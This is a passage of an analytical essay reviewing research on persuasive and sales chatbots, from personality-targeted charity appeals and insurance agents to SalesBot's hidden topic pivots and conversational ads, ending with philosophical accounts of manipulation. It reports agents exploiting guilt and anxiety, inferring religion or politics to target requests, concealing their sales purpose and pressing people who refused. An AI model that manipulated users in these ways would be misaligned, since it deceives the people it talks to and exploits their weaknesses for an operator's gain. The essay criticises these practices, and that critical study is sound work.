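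The next step was to fit the tactic to the person. In *Counterfactual Reasoning Using Predicted Latent Personality Dimensions for Optimizing Persuasion Outcome*, Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues (2024) trained a model to estimate a user's Big Five traits from each exchange. A second model generated versions of the recorded conversations in which the persuader said something different, and the agent learned to choose the lines with the highest predicted donation.

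In a worked example from *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies* (Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues, 2025), a persuadee said that the charity hadn't convinced them. The real persuader replied with a small request and got $0.05. When the software swapped in a logical appeal from another conversation, the predicted donation rose to $0.10, and with a newly generated continuation it rose to $1.00. The two higher amounts are a model's estimates of what this person would have given after conversations that never took place.

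### An agent that guesses at personality

Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, put these ideas into an agent that can hold a whole conversation. At each turn it works as follows:

1. It sorts the user's message into one of 23 types, such as a question about the charity or a negative reaction to donating. It answers direct questions with prepared replies.
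2. For other messages, it estimates a profile of the user from the latest exchange, in the form of 81 numbers.
3. It joins these to 384 numbers that represent the conversation so far.
4. A neural network scores each of 27 possible moves, and the agent takes the one with the highest score.
5. It looks up sentences that human persuaders used for that move and picks one that suits the conversation. If none is close enough, a language model writes a reply.

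The score in step 4 is an estimate of all the reward still to come if the agent makes that move now. During training, the network compares each score with

r + 0.99 × Q′

where r is the reward for the current turn and Q′ is the estimated score of the best move at the next turn. It then adjusts itself to narrow the gap. The reward is

r = 0.4 × agreement + 0.4 × donation − 0.2 × change of mind

The last term is a penalty applied when users go back on what they said, like the 88 who agreed and gave nothing. Unlike the camera agent's reward, this one has no term for the user's satisfaction.

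The 81 numbers come from 32 attributes that the dataset records for each person, 25 numerical and seven categorical. The paper calls them all "personality-related", but the numerical total matches the 23 psychological scores plus age and income, and the categorical total matches sex, race, education, marital status, employment, religion and political ideology. If these are the attributes used, the agent is guessing a stranger's religion and politics from a few lines of chat and using the guess to decide how to ask for money. The paper says that inferring personality from dialogue, rather than relying on fixed stereotypes, avoids manipulative persuasion, but a guess at someone's religion from how they write could easily be a stereotype too.

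This agent was trained and tested only with a language model playing the persuadee, in 1,000 conversations for training and 240 for each test. Versions that used the profile generally earned more reward, and the penalty for changes of mind reduced these changes and slightly raised donations. But the rewards were predictions. The component that predicted agreement explained only 1.5% of the variation in real people's agreement, which was not significantly more than zero. The one that predicted donations explained 15.5% of the variation in donations. An agent trained this way learns to increase its predicted rewards, which is useful only as far as the predictions are accurate for real people.

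The simulated persuadee was also flawed. In the paper's sample conversation, it seems to slip into the persuader's role. It calls the chance to donate "a fantastic opportunity", and when the agent asks how much it would like to give, it replies by asking whether $2 would feel comfortable and adds that this could feed five children for a month.

### When simulated and real people disagree

Tests with simulated users can mislead. In *DiPS*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026) built an agent to persuade residents to leave a town threatened by wildfire. At each turn, it chose between several styles of persuasion taken from earlier conversations, and it was rewarded only when a resident agreed to go. With simulated residents, it succeeded in 17 of 27 conversations, while a language model with no special training succeeded in 22 of 27. When people played the same residents, the agent succeeded in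 44 of 54 conversations and the language model in 42 of 54.

The adaptive agent looked clearly worse in simulation and about as good with people. The researchers then rewrote the simulated residents to insist on having their particular concerns met, and the adaptive agent did better, 92% to 88%. The revised simulation may be better, but the ranking again depended on how the simulated people were written.

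Human operators did better than the language models with one resident, Ross, a van driver stranded on the road with elderly passengers who can't walk far. In an earlier study, human operators persuaded Ross in 27 of 29 conversations, with experimenters playing him through recorded lines. The language models persuaded him in 9 of 18, with study participants playing him, and this difference may explain part of the gap. Ross's apparent resistance to persuasion came from a practical problem that no change of tone would have solved. He needed somebody to send a vehicle, and the models tended to reassure him without making a definite commitment.

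### Selling car insurance

In *PersuaRL*, Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that sells motor insurance and adapts to the customer's mood and aims rather than to a personality profile. They knew of no dataset of persuasive insurance conversations, so they made one. People wrote 50 conversations by hand, the language model GPT-4o generated many more in the same style, and annotators filtered them, leaving 1,931.

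The agent has four "experts", each a small language model trained for one job. One suggests a tactic, one works out what the customer wants, one picks out insurance terms, and one classifies whether the customer sounds positive, neutral or negative. A selector chooses which experts to use at each turn, and another model writes the reply from their output. To train the selector, the researchers had it try eight selections for the same point in a conversation, scored the reply each one produced, and made the better selections more likely.

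The score has five parts:

R = β₁R₁ + β₂R₂ + β₃R₃ + β₄R₄ + β₅R₅

The weights β add up to 1. R₁ rewards a reply that fits the appropriate tactic, R₂ one that fits the customer's aim, R₃ relevance to the conversation, and R₄ wording that differs from the agent's previous reply. R₅ is a language model's rating of how persuasive and engaging the reply is. None of them measures whether the customer buys a policy or whether it suits them. The paper describes its approach as avoiding repetitive pressure, but R₄ only discourages repeated words, so an agent could keep pressing the same point without penalty if it worded it differently each time.

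On these terms, the training worked well. Annotators with experience of insurance dialogue rated replies from 1 to 5. The largest version scored 4.54 for persuasive effectiveness and 4.45 for "resistance handling", compared with 3.10 and 3.76 for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset. But no customer took part, real or simulated. The agent wrote one reply at a time to conversations that were already complete, and the customer's next line stayed the same whatever it wrote. The annotators could therefore judge how well a reply seemed to handle resistance, but not how a customer would react to it.

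The sentiment expert, which reads the customer's mood, also contributed least. When the researchers removed the experts one at a time, the replies moved least from the reference answers without it and furthest without the tactics expert. This measures resemblance to the dataset, so it doesn't show what would have persuaded a customer.

### Persuading people who have said no

Several of these papers treat success with reluctant people as a mark of quality. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) describes an agent that switches between emotional and logical appeals according to how the user seems to be thinking. When the user is sceptical, the agent tries to find out why and answer the concern. The paper criticizes agents that merely follow instructions for being too passive and conceding too early, and some partly trained versions for becoming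 too aggressive once a user declines.

Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026) go furthest in this direction in *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*. They expanded the ten tactics to 31, adding some from marketing and psychology, such as scarcity ("only a few left"), time pressure, and opening with a large request so that the real one seems modest. They put the list in GPT-4o's instructions, without any training, and had it consider the conversation, choose a tactic and write a reply.

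GPT-4o also played the persuadees, using profiles of 300 real people from the charity dataset. Each started at one of five levels of willingness, from "very keen" to "explicit non-donor". In Japanese, the agent given all 31 tactics with descriptions persuaded 83% of these simulated people, compared with 76% for an agent given the original ten and 55% for one given no list. Among the 62 explicit non-donors, the three agents persuaded 31, 21 and 5 respectively. According to the paper's abstract, the new framework "excelled at persuading individuals with initially low intent".

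In the same test in English, the agent with 31 tactics persuaded only 14 of the 62 non-donors, the agent with ten persuaded 6, and the agent with no list persuaded none. Changing the language more than halved the first agent's result, so its 31 conversions in Japanese probably depended a lot on how GPT-4o plays a reluctant person in that language. The researchers also instructed GPT-4o to donate if it felt convinced. They had first told the simulated persuadees to resist, but dropped this because the replies became repetitive.

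The longer list also mattered less than its length suggests. Nearly half of the agent's messages in Japanese used just two of the old tactics, the emotional appeal and the small first request. Time pressure and scarcity together made up about 3%. When people compared whole conversations, they preferred the 31-tactic agent to the ten-tactic one 72.5% of the time. When they found the 31-tactic agent's conversations unrealistic, it was often because the agent pushed suggestions without enough regard for the other person's point of view.

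Trying to change the mind of someone who has said no isn't wrong in principle. People sometimes refuse because they are misinformed, and a good answer can correct that. But the measure groups all refusals together. In one of the failed conversations, the persuadee explains that they are being careful with money and can't consider donating. The agent later asks them to imagine their $1 bringing "a ray of hope" to a child affected by war. They reply that it sounds wonderful but they still can't afford it. The paper presents this as a poor choice of tactic, but the persuadee's first refusal may already have been final.

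Nozue and colleagues call the agent's success with unwilling people "a cause for concern" in their ethics section. They propose a filter for emotional appeals and time pressure aimed at vulnerable people, and human approval of messages in sensitive settings. Both safeguards are plans for later work and were not part of the paper's tests.

### Answering a worry or using a weakness

A user who couldn't afford to give also appeared in one of Shi and colleagues' real conversations. The user said that they had just started working, and later that they felt bad about not being able to give. The agent replied that many people feel they "are not good enough and are not worthy", then said that even a small donation would help. The user donated $0.50, gave the agent top marks in every category, and praised its patience.

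Another version of the agent met a user who gave much the same excuse. It said that was all right, mentioned that they could give up to $2, and went on chatting about children and schools. The user gave nothing and rated the agent five out of five overall. The paper comments that this version "didn't try hard". Both users left content, so their ratings can't show whether the first agent took advantage of its user.

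Arguably it did. The user had given a reason for not donating, and the agent appealed to their guilt about that reason instead of addressing it. A user in the 2024 study asked how they could know their money wouldn't go to waste. An agent that answers with the charity's accounts is also fitting its argument to the person, but to a concern that ought to affect the decision. The same goes for sending Ross a vehicle. Neuroticism, however, shouldn't affect the decision, because an anxious person has no more reason to donate than a calm one. An agent that asks anxious people about their children because they then tend to give is using the trait to get a donation.

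This test handles the clear cases, but some traits both give a person a reason to buy and make them easier to exploit. An anxious driver, for example, may get real peace of mind from fuller insurance. An agent that accurately explains what the policy covers helps that driver, while one that describes more accidents exploits the anxiety.

Personality can also affect how well people follow an argument. *Persuasion for Good* justifies personalisation partly for this reason, citing a psychological theory that people engage with a message when they are motivated and able to think it through. If an extrovert takes in the facts about a war better through a story, the story may help them decide well. But a manipulative story could raise donations by as much as a helpful one, so an agent rewarded for donations would learn to tell both.

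The ethics statement in *Persuasion for Good* calls for safeguards that would make the difference easier to see. It says that the intention to benefit the persuadee must come before the ability to persuade. Users should know that they are talking to a machine and be able to reach the people behind it, and researchers should explain any analysis of users' personality and get their active consent. The charity task fits the first requirement awkwardly, because the persuadee gives money to benefit children. Shi and colleagues did not tell users until the end that they had been talking to a chatbot. An agent that infers personality from ordinary chat doesn't need a questionnaire, so users have no obvious moment to refuse the analysis.

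The original experiment included one useful check on pressure: people chose their donation in private after the conversation ended. The 88 who agreed to donate and then gave nothing may have said yes mainly to be polite or to end the conversation. An agent rewarded only for what people do afterwards would gain nothing from such agreements. Zeng and colleagues' penalty for changes of mind partly achieves this, but an agent can avoid the penalty either by getting only agreements that people mean or by making it harder for them to back out.

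## Changing the subject to reach a sale

The people who talked to the charity agents knew from the start that the conversation would be about a charity, but someone chatting casually with a sales agent may not expect to discuss a product. Before it can use any tactic, the agent has to move the conversation from the user's subject to something its operator sells. The topic pivot is the turn or turns in which it does this. The movie program made one when it answered a remark about superhero films by naming a superhero as its favourite.

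An agent can also change the subject for the user's benefit. *Roll Up Your Sleeves* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes TacoBot, an assistant that guides people through recipes and household jobs. Users can chat about other things along the way, and after a while TacoBot prompts them to go back to the recipe. Because they chose the recipe, the prompt helps them do what they came to do. A sales agent may instead have to find a task for a user who came without one.

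### Wishes that nobody has stated

Agents usually find an opening for a sale by looking for an implicit intent, a wish that the user has not stated but that the agent infers from small talk. The SalesBot paper by Chiu and colleagues gives the example of a user who remarks, "I never visit France, but I heard that it is a good place." It treats this as a sign that the user wants to find tourist attractions. An explicit request would be "Find me the landmarks in Paris."

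An agent can also misunderstand a stated request, but a user who asks for landmarks and gets a list of hotels can point out the mistake. When a user only makes a remark about France, there is no request to check the answer against. The user may have longed to go there for years or may just be making conversation.

Chiu and colleagues define an intent as something the user desires to do, or is very likely to do if someone encourages them. The second half of that definition is so broad that it doesn't distinguish a wish the salesperson has noticed from one the salesperson is about to create. Many people with a free evening could be talked into seeing a film, so by this standard they already have the intent to see one.

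In practice the two are often hard to tell apart, and people don't always mind. A friend who hears that you have never been to France and mentions a cheap flight has done you a favour, even if you weren't thinking of going. But the friend earns nothing from the flight, and you know why they brought it up.

### How SalesBot builds a conversation

SalesBot is a method for producing sales conversations automatically, so that other researchers can train agents on them. (An unrelated system in *Salespeople vs SalesBot* (2023) has the same name.) It works in four steps:

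1. Two copies of BlenderBot, a chat program, talk to each other. One plays a customer and the other a salesperson, and each has its own persona, so that the conversations cover a range of subjects.
2. At each turn, a question-answering model checks for six intents: finding films, getting film times, finding attractions, looking up music, looking up a song and playing a song. For films, the question is "Is the user asking about finding movies?" If the model answers yes, the program treats the intent as present.
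3. The program adds a task-oriented dialogue on that subject, such as choosing a film. It either takes one from an existing collection or has two more BlenderBots, trained for the purpose, generate a new one.
4. The program writes the pivot, a single line in which the salesperson moves from the chat to the task. A template supplies a first version, such as "Do you want to find movies by genre and optionally director?" A language model then rewrites it, in this case as "Are you interested in watching any movie?"

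Chang and Chen later printed one of these conversations in *Injecting Salesperson's Dialogue Strategies in Large Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to show what was wrong with them. The customer mentions a car accident they had as a teenager. The salesperson expresses sympathy, claims to have been in a few accidents too, including one on a motorcycle, then asks about hobbies. The customer likes watching films, playing video games and reading. The salesperson asks, "What movie do you want to play?" The customer answers that they want to see a film "while I'm over there", although nobody has mentioned a place.

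The jump from a car accident to a film is clumsy, but the detector's output is understandable because the customer had just said they liked films. They had also said they liked video games and reading, which weren't on the list. An agent of this kind looks for signs of things it can sell, so it tends to pass over the customer's other interests.

Chiu and colleagues also had no large collection of implicit intents, so they trained the detector on task-oriented dialogues, in which customers say what they want, and then applied it to small talk. The wording of the detector's question suits stated requests too. A customer who says they love going to the cinema isn't "asking about finding movies", so a model that interprets the question literally should answer no.

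The researchers had crowd workers rank three detectors' guesses about what the customer wanted in 1,500 snippets of conversation. The best detector had an average rank of 1.74 and the worst 2.00. A developer can use these ranks to choose a detector, but the best of three guesses can still be wrong. The customer in each snippet was also a program, so it had no actual wish for the detectors to identify.

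### A customer who has already said yes

In the finished conversation the pivot comes before the customer's reply, but SalesBot writes it afterwards. Let u be the customer's last line of small talk and u′ their first line about the task. The language model then composes the pivot a one word (or part of a word) at a time, according to the probability

p(a | u, u′) = p(a₁ | u, u′) × p(a₂ | u, u′, a₁) × p(a₃ | u, u′, a₁, a₂) × …

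where a₁, a₂ and so on are the words of the pivot. Each word therefore depends on what the customer has just said and also on what the customer is going to say. The code that Chiu and colleagues published runs in the same order: it joins the small talk to the task dialogue and only then generates the line between them.

In the film example, the customer's next line is "I'm looking for a movie to watch", and the program has to find a question that could have led to it. This is a sensible way to join two unrelated pieces of text, but it means the customer's agreement is fixed before the salesperson makes the offer. Customers in this data can later turn down a particular song or film, but not the change of subject. An agent trained on these conversations would get hundreds of examples of clumsy changes of subject, none of which fail, much as an agent trained on the household robot's dialogues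 would get no examples of a refusal that lasts.

The two halves of a conversation sometimes don't match. One customer says they would love to go to London and see the museums and historical sights. After the change of subject, the same customer asks for attractions in San Francisco, because the second half came from a dialogue about that city.

### Lessons for a beginner

Chiu and colleagues had crowd workers rate 3,916 of the conversations on scales from 1 to 5, with three people rating each one. The raters scored the recommendations slightly above neutral for relevance, and the pivots between neutral and somewhat aggressive. They gave most conversations an overall score above neutral.

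These scores depend on what the raters thought they were doing. The instructions said that a beginner salesperson was studying old conversations to learn how to sell more and needed help telling good examples from bad ones. The raters didn't know that machines had written the dialogues. For the overall score, they judged whether the beginner should learn from the conversation, with 5 meaning he should "keep it deeply in his mind".

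Raters did consider the customer's point of view when they scored aggressiveness. A score of 1 meant the conversation flowed naturally into the recommendation and the rater would have felt very comfortable as the customer. A score of 5 meant the salesperson "suddenly starts to recommend an item" and the rater would have felt very uncomfortable. Because the scale measures only suddenness and discomfort, a salesperson who gradually led a contented customer to a useless product would score 1.

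Nobody asked the raters whether the customer wanted the film or would have been better off with an answer about video games. Chiu and colleagues still take the relevance scores as a sign that their simulated salesperson can sell "without annoying customers". A third party can judge whether a film is relevant to a conversation, but that judgment is weak evidence of how a customer would take the suggestion.

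### SalesBot 2.0

Chang and Chen thought the original conversations were incoherent and too aggressive, so they had the language model GPT-3.5 rewrite them in four stages. First, it looks for lines of small talk that don't fit and revises the conversation. Second, it chooses the task the conversation could most reasonably turn to. Third, it continues the conversation until the customer brings up that task. Fourth, it marks the line where the customer does so, which is where a trained agent should hand over to a program that finds the film or books the table.

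The list of possible tasks is longer now and includes restaurants, hotels, events, car hire, buses and flights. In the second stage, Chang and Chen instructed the model that it "MUST choose one" of them. The original detector could return "no" for all six questions, in which case the customer was not steered towards a sale. The new version treats every conversation as a business opportunity, even if the customer has given no sign of wanting anything.

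The third stage lengthens the average pivot from 1 turn to about 4.5. Chang and Chen asked for at least five turns on each topic, and for intermediate topics wherever the jump to the task was too great. They also defined a smooth pivot as one with a longer conversation. The customer still has to give in, because under the instructions the customer "should then somehow mention the given intent".

### The four thoughts of SalesAgent

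Chang and Chen then trained a small language model, Llama 2, on the new conversations and called the result SalesAgent. Before each reply, SalesAgent generates a "thought", a sentence that sums up what the user wants and determines the next move. There are four kinds:

- The user has not implied any of the intents on the list, so the agent should continue the small talk.
- The user has implied an intent, so the agent should pivot smoothly towards it.
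- The user has not changed the subject since the pivot, so the agent should stay on it.
- The user has explicitly shown the intent, and the agent can hand over to the program that handles the task.

A developer can read these thoughts to see why the agent made each move, which is much harder with a model that produces only replies. The developer can also easily see that none of the thoughts covers a user who has declined. If the user changes the subject, the agent can return to small talk and then pivot again. A user who goes along with the new subject, perhaps only out of politeness, gives the agent a reason to continue.

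The researchers compared SalesAgent with the same model trained on the original SalesBot data. Each version held 250 conversations with another copy of Llama 2, which simulated users based on 50 personas. GPT-4, a stronger language model, then scored the conversations from 0 to 100.

| | Trained on SalesBot 1.0 | Trained on SalesBot 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressiveness (lower is better) | 72.9 | 40.4 |
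| Smoothness | 42.9 | 68.6 |
| Naturalness | 55.6 | 78.2 |
| Consistency | 57.6 | 78.1 |
| Average number of turns | 7.4 | 12.6 |
| Conversations handed over to the sales task | 100% | 59.6% |

The version trained on the new data clearly converses better than the older one. Its consistency rose from 57.6 to 78.1, a gain of 36 percent, though the paper reports nearly 50 percent. But the older version was a weak baseline. In a sample conversation, it answers the user's "Hello" with "I don't like to eat at that restaurant." Some of the fall in aggressiveness may have come from the new version giving fewer nonsensical replies.

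SalesAgent also often failed to follow its own strategy. On 500 well-rated dialogues, it chose both the labelled intent and the labelled move in only 32% of turns, compared with 17% for the older version.

GPT-4 did all the scoring, so the figures don't measure how a person would have felt in the conversations. Newer models still predict people's preferences poorly in a related task. For *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare chatbot answers that had the same advertisement in different places, then asked eight leading models to predict the choices. The best model was right about half the time, with three options to choose from (either answer or a tie). When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their decisions.

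### Smoother or better hidden?

The instructions for the third stage end with a note that "both the user and agent should not explicitly disclose the intent". The conversation should instead drift naturally towards its purpose. So when the new data seem less pushy than the old, it is partly because the salesperson no longer reveals that purpose.

The scoring has the same bias. Chang and Chen told GPT-4 to rate an agent as smooth if it can steer the conversation towards a topic "without explicit transition", and as very aggressive if it offers the user a choice of tasks before the user has explicitly asked for one. Suppose an agent says, in the middle of a chat about books, "I can also suggest restaurants, if you'd like." The offer is polite and easy to refuse, but under these definitions it would make the agent less smooth and more aggressive. An agent that steered the chat to restaurants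 without saying why would do well on both measures.

Chang and Chen didn't necessarily set out to deceive anyone. They wanted dialogue that sounded natural, and people rarely announce their intentions in natural conversation. Salvi and colleagues, by contrast, later told sales models to conceal their persuasion. But whatever Chang and Chen intended, a model trained on the SalesBot 2.0 conversations learns from what is in them.

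In the paper's main illustration of SalesAgent, the user says that they love cooking and reading. The agent asks about recipes, then claims to have just finished a mystery novel. The user mostly prefers science fiction and fantasy, and asks whether the agent has read any good ones. The agent's thought at this point is that the user has implicitly mentioned wanting to find a restaurant, and it replies, "Speaking of sci-fi and fantasy, have you ever been to a themed restaurant?"

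The user hasn't, but likes the idea and asks whether there are any nearby. The agent recommends a *Star Wars* restaurant a few blocks away, then brings up fusion cuisine. When the user asks what a fusion restaurant is like, the agent treats this question as an explicit sign of intent and hands over to the restaurant finder.

It is hard to see how a taste for science fiction implies a wish to eat out. The user had mentioned cooking earlier, which is at least about food, but the agent linked its suggestion to the books. The user had also asked for a good book, and the agent ignored the request, presumably because books weren't among the things it could sell. A shop assistant who did that would seem rude. The words "speaking of" hide the rudeness by making the agent appear to follow the user's lead when it was really steering toward something it could sell.

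In the agent's favour, the user ends up asking for a nearby restaurant, which is close to a stated request, and people do enjoy discovering things they weren't looking for. But the agent could have led the user to the same discovery openly, by saying that it helps people find restaurants and that there was one nearby for science-fiction fans. A user who liked the idea could have said so. Only users who would rather not talk to a restaurant agent would have reacted differently, and they most need to know the agent's purpose.

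The hand-over in another sample conversation is more doubtful. The simulated user, an enthusiast for ancient history, asks for the agent's favourite theory about the location of Atlantis. The agent responds by asking whether the user has ever stayed in a hotel "that felt like a step back in time". The user has, describes the furnishings, and asks which hotels of that sort the agent has stayed in. The agent then hands over to the hotel search. The fourth thought is supposed to require an explicit wish, but the user has only asked a polite question about the agent's travels.

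### Does a slower pivot make it easier to say no?

The best defence of the longer pivots is that they give the user more chances to refuse. When the salesperson jumps straight from hobbies to "What movie do you want to play?", the user has to go along with it or object on the spot. Over four or five turns, a user who isn't interested can give short answers or change the subject. The results seem to support this, since SalesAgent handed over only 59.6% of its users, while the older version handed over all of them.

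An agent that sometimes ends a conversation without a hand-over is better than one that never does. But time to refuse helps only people who know there is something to refuse. A question about themed restaurants sounds like small talk, and most people would answer it that way.

The simulated users' instructions listed the topics that didn't interest them. If the agent raised one, they were to say "I don't want to talk about this" and not ask for recommendations. In effect, this warned them about the sales pitch before the conversation began. Real users wouldn't have that warning, so how often the simulated users escaped the pitch is weak evidence of how often real users would.

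Some of the fall in hand-overs probably has nothing to do with refusals. Chang and Chen found that the older version pivoted in nearly half of all cases, while the newer one tended to keep chatting. An agent that makes fewer attempts will hand over fewer users, including some who would have been glad of the help. Testing whether longer pivots protect people would require separate hand-over rates for interested and uninterested users, but Chang and Chen report a single rate for everyone.

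So the defence justifies the pace of the pivot but not the secrecy. An agent could say, when it first mentions restaurants, that it finds them for people, and then chat for another five turns. The user would have the same time to decide and would know what they were deciding. Whether keeping quiet about the purpose amounts to manipulation depends on how much weight one gives to hiddenness. Measures of smoothness and aggressiveness can't settle this, because an agent can score well on them through either tact or concealment.

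### What happens with real people

The movie program pivoted in conversations with 150 people, but most later research on pivots has used recorded or simulated conversations. *Enhancing Target-Guided Proactive Dialogue Systems via Conversational Scenario Modeling and Intent-Keyword Bridging* (Li, Li and Kong, 2026) also uses such conversations. Its agent uses the user's profile and plans several turns ahead to reach a target fixed in advance, such as playing a particular piece of music.

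On one of the researchers' datasets, a large general-purpose model given written instructions missed the target in 3.8% of cases, compared with 19.8% for their own much smaller system. They object that the large model succeeded by "abruptly forcing target achievement", because its wording differed more from the reference dialogues. But a reply can differ from the reference wording without being abrupt, and the comparison doesn't show which system users would rather talk to.

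Real users often follow a chatbot's suggestions for continuing a conversation. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied about 825,000 ChatGPT exchanges that 300 people agreed to share. It looked for replies that ended with a follow-up question or a request for more information. Users went along with one in 18.3% of exchanges and didn't in 24.6%, so they followed about 43% of these suggestions. The share of conversations in which they followed at least one rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the study period.

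That rise may only mean that ChatGPT started making more suggestions. Many were probably useful, since a chatbot often needs more information to do what the user asked. None of this was selling, but it shows that people are used to letting a chatbot propose the next step, and a sales agent could take advantage of that habit.

*AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used in Microsoft's assistant Copilot that infers users' unstated wishes, or "latent commercial intent", from their conversations and uses them to choose advertisements. The system doesn't change the subject, but it has to decide when a conversation calls for an ad, which is much the same problem SalesBot's detector has to solve.

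One user asked which shade of concealer would suit them. GPT-5, working from written instructions, chose to show ads because the user would probably need to buy concealer eventually. Human annotators had marked the case as one for no ads, because the user wanted advice and the assistant could give it. GPT-5's reasoning is close to Chiu and colleagues' definition of an intent. The example shows a flaw in that definition, because the user may well buy a concealer one day but wasn't asking about buying one.

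Zuo and colleagues trained their own model on the annotators' decisions. A correct decision earns it 1 point, a missed opportunity costs it 1, and an unwanted ad costs it 2. If p is the probability that an ad is appropriate, showing one earns on average

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

and showing none earns

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.

The first is larger when p is above 0.6. If both mistakes carried a 1-point penalty, the threshold would be 0.5, so the extra penalty adds only a little caution. SalesBot 2.0 has no such caution built in, since it has to choose a task every time. The trained model's rate of unwanted ads was 39% lower than GPT-5's, and it didn't miss more of the suitable occasions.

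Even so, users saw more advertising. In a 20-day trial in Copilot, the whole system raised ad coverage by 74% and a standard measure of advertising revenue by 22%. The annotators also used Microsoft's guidelines to judge which ads were "unwanted", without input from the users themselves.

Ai and colleagues' comparison of advertisements is the closest test of whether an ad has to be hidden to read smoothly. They showed people the same chatbot answers with the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, and with or without a "Sponsored" label. From people's choices, they calculated a preference score for each position. The four scores add up to 1, so 0.25 means no particular preference.

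People liked an unlabelled ad best when it was blended into the text late in the answer (0.352, compared with 0.281 after the answer), but they preferred a labelled ad after the answer (0.364, compared with 0.252 late in it). An earlier experiment with 179 participants, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), found that disclosure had a similar effect. Participants rated a chatbot's answers with hidden ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads, but found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive when it disclosed the ads.

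The participants in Ai and colleagues' experiment knew they were looking at ads whether or not the ads were labelled, because several of the questions were about them, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone was fooled. A label in the middle of a paragraph also interrupts the reading, whatever it says. Still, the result suggests that designers who test only unlabelled ads will choose the wrong place for them. People said they would be most likely to click a labelled ad when it came after the answer, so the operator wouldn't necessarily lose clicks by keeping the ad separate.

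### Asking the customer

The best evidence about how customers react to sales talk itself comes from the earphone experiment of Hentona and colleagues, in which customers marked how each of the seller's lines affected their willingness to go along. None of the SalesBot ratings provide the customer's own view of each line.

According to the marks, the customer's willingness rose shortly after the start and again just before the end in conversations that raised their intention to buy, and fell at both points in the others. The most successful model the researchers trained built up to the sale in stages and began to aim for acceptance only from the seventh turn.

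GPT-4o did better in less time, averaging 5.8 turns per conversation compared with 9.1, which weakens that apparent support for the slow approach. Customers' willingness was also higher with GPT-4o throughout. The comparison shows that a seller can get to the point quickly without putting people off, though it doesn't prove that brevity helps, because GPT-4o is a stronger model.

These customers were already looking at a page about earphones, so the seller didn't need to change the subject or hide the purpose of the conversation. In one of the recorded conversations, the seller began with "Hello. What are you looking for?" and the customer said they wanted earphones with good sound and didn't have much money. The earphones were fictional, so no sale took place, but the seller learned what the customer wanted in one exchange, by asking. SalesAgent tries to infer this from a user's taste in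 novels.

An agent can also make money while being open about its purpose. Tannenbaum's agent Javo greets visitors on a shop's product pages after 25 seconds, at most once per visit, and introduces itself as an AI shopping assistant. In the company's own trial, sites with Javo earned 10% more per visitor than the same sites without an agent. The trial didn't test an agent that opened with small talk and didn't mention its purpose, so it can't show whether such an agent would have sold more.

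## When persuasion becomes manipulation

Javo tells shoppers that it is an AI shopping assistant, while SalesAgent changed the subject from science fiction to restaurants without saying why. Most people would be more likely to call SalesAgent manipulative. Explaining why is harder because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, so the same agent may be manipulative on one account but not on another.

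The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has run out of good arguments. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag her or threaten to sulk. People ordinarily call all of these manipulation, even though some, like exaggeration, mislead Tonya and others, like nagging, do not. The entry also separates the question of which kinds of influence are manipulative from the question of when manipulation is wrong. For example, an interrogator might manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. This is still manipulation, but few people would say the interrogator should not have done it.

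### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudges

Rational persuasion means giving people reasons they can weigh for themselves. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late in summer. She can point out that shoppers stay out later on long days, so the team would probably earn more commission. She can also offer overtime pay. Susser and colleagues count both as persuasion, because the staff can think it over and refuse.

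If she threatens to sack anyone who goes home, she coerces them by leaving them only one acceptable option. They still know what is happening and why they are obeying. If she has no power to sack anyone, she also deceives them about their options.

Susser and colleagues treat deception as one of the manipulator's tools, but a manipulator can also use the truth. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to stop you from flying and tells you about real, recent plane crashes. The camera-selling agent did something similar when it praised its camera's performance and left out the weak zoom.

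A nudge presents a choice in a way that predictably changes what people choose, without removing any options or making them much more expensive. A cafeteria manager can put fruit at eye level, and a surgeon can say that 90% of patients survive an operation rather than that 10% die. Some defenders of nudges argue that this can't be manipulation, because the surgeon has to present the figure one way or the other. The encyclopedia entry replies that passengers on a crowded subway train can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. Similarly, a sales agent has to mention some product first, but that doesn't justify its operator in choosing the one with the highest commission.

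Susser and colleagues consider a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people make decisions. A nutrition label is not manipulative by this definition because it is openly displayed and does not exploit such a weakness.

### Five accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The target isn't aware of it, or the manipulator has made it hard to notice by undermining assumptions that people can usually rely on. Under this definition, influence can be open even if people don't fully understand the psychology behind it. Most smokers can guess why there are gruesome pictures on cigarette packets and roughly how they are meant to work. But if it came out that the alcohol industry had paid officials to put them there so that people would drink instead of smoking, smokers would rightly feel manipulated, even though the pictures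 would be just as accurate.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is open. In one of his examples, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, an employee openly tempts a recovering alcoholic colleague to drink so that the colleague will miss a promotion. Susser and colleagues discuss both kinds of case and deny that either is manipulation. They argue that people who can see what is happening either can't resist, and so have been coerced, or can resist but give in for bad reasons.

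Klenk also thinks that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend too much on the victim. For example, a car salesperson might tell a buyer to imagine what colleagues would think of the car. If the buyer sees through this, the account implies that the salesperson hasn't manipulated them, although the same tactic would have counted as manipulation with a less observant buyer. Susser and colleagues partly answer this objection by recommending that we judge practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people, even if they don't work every time.

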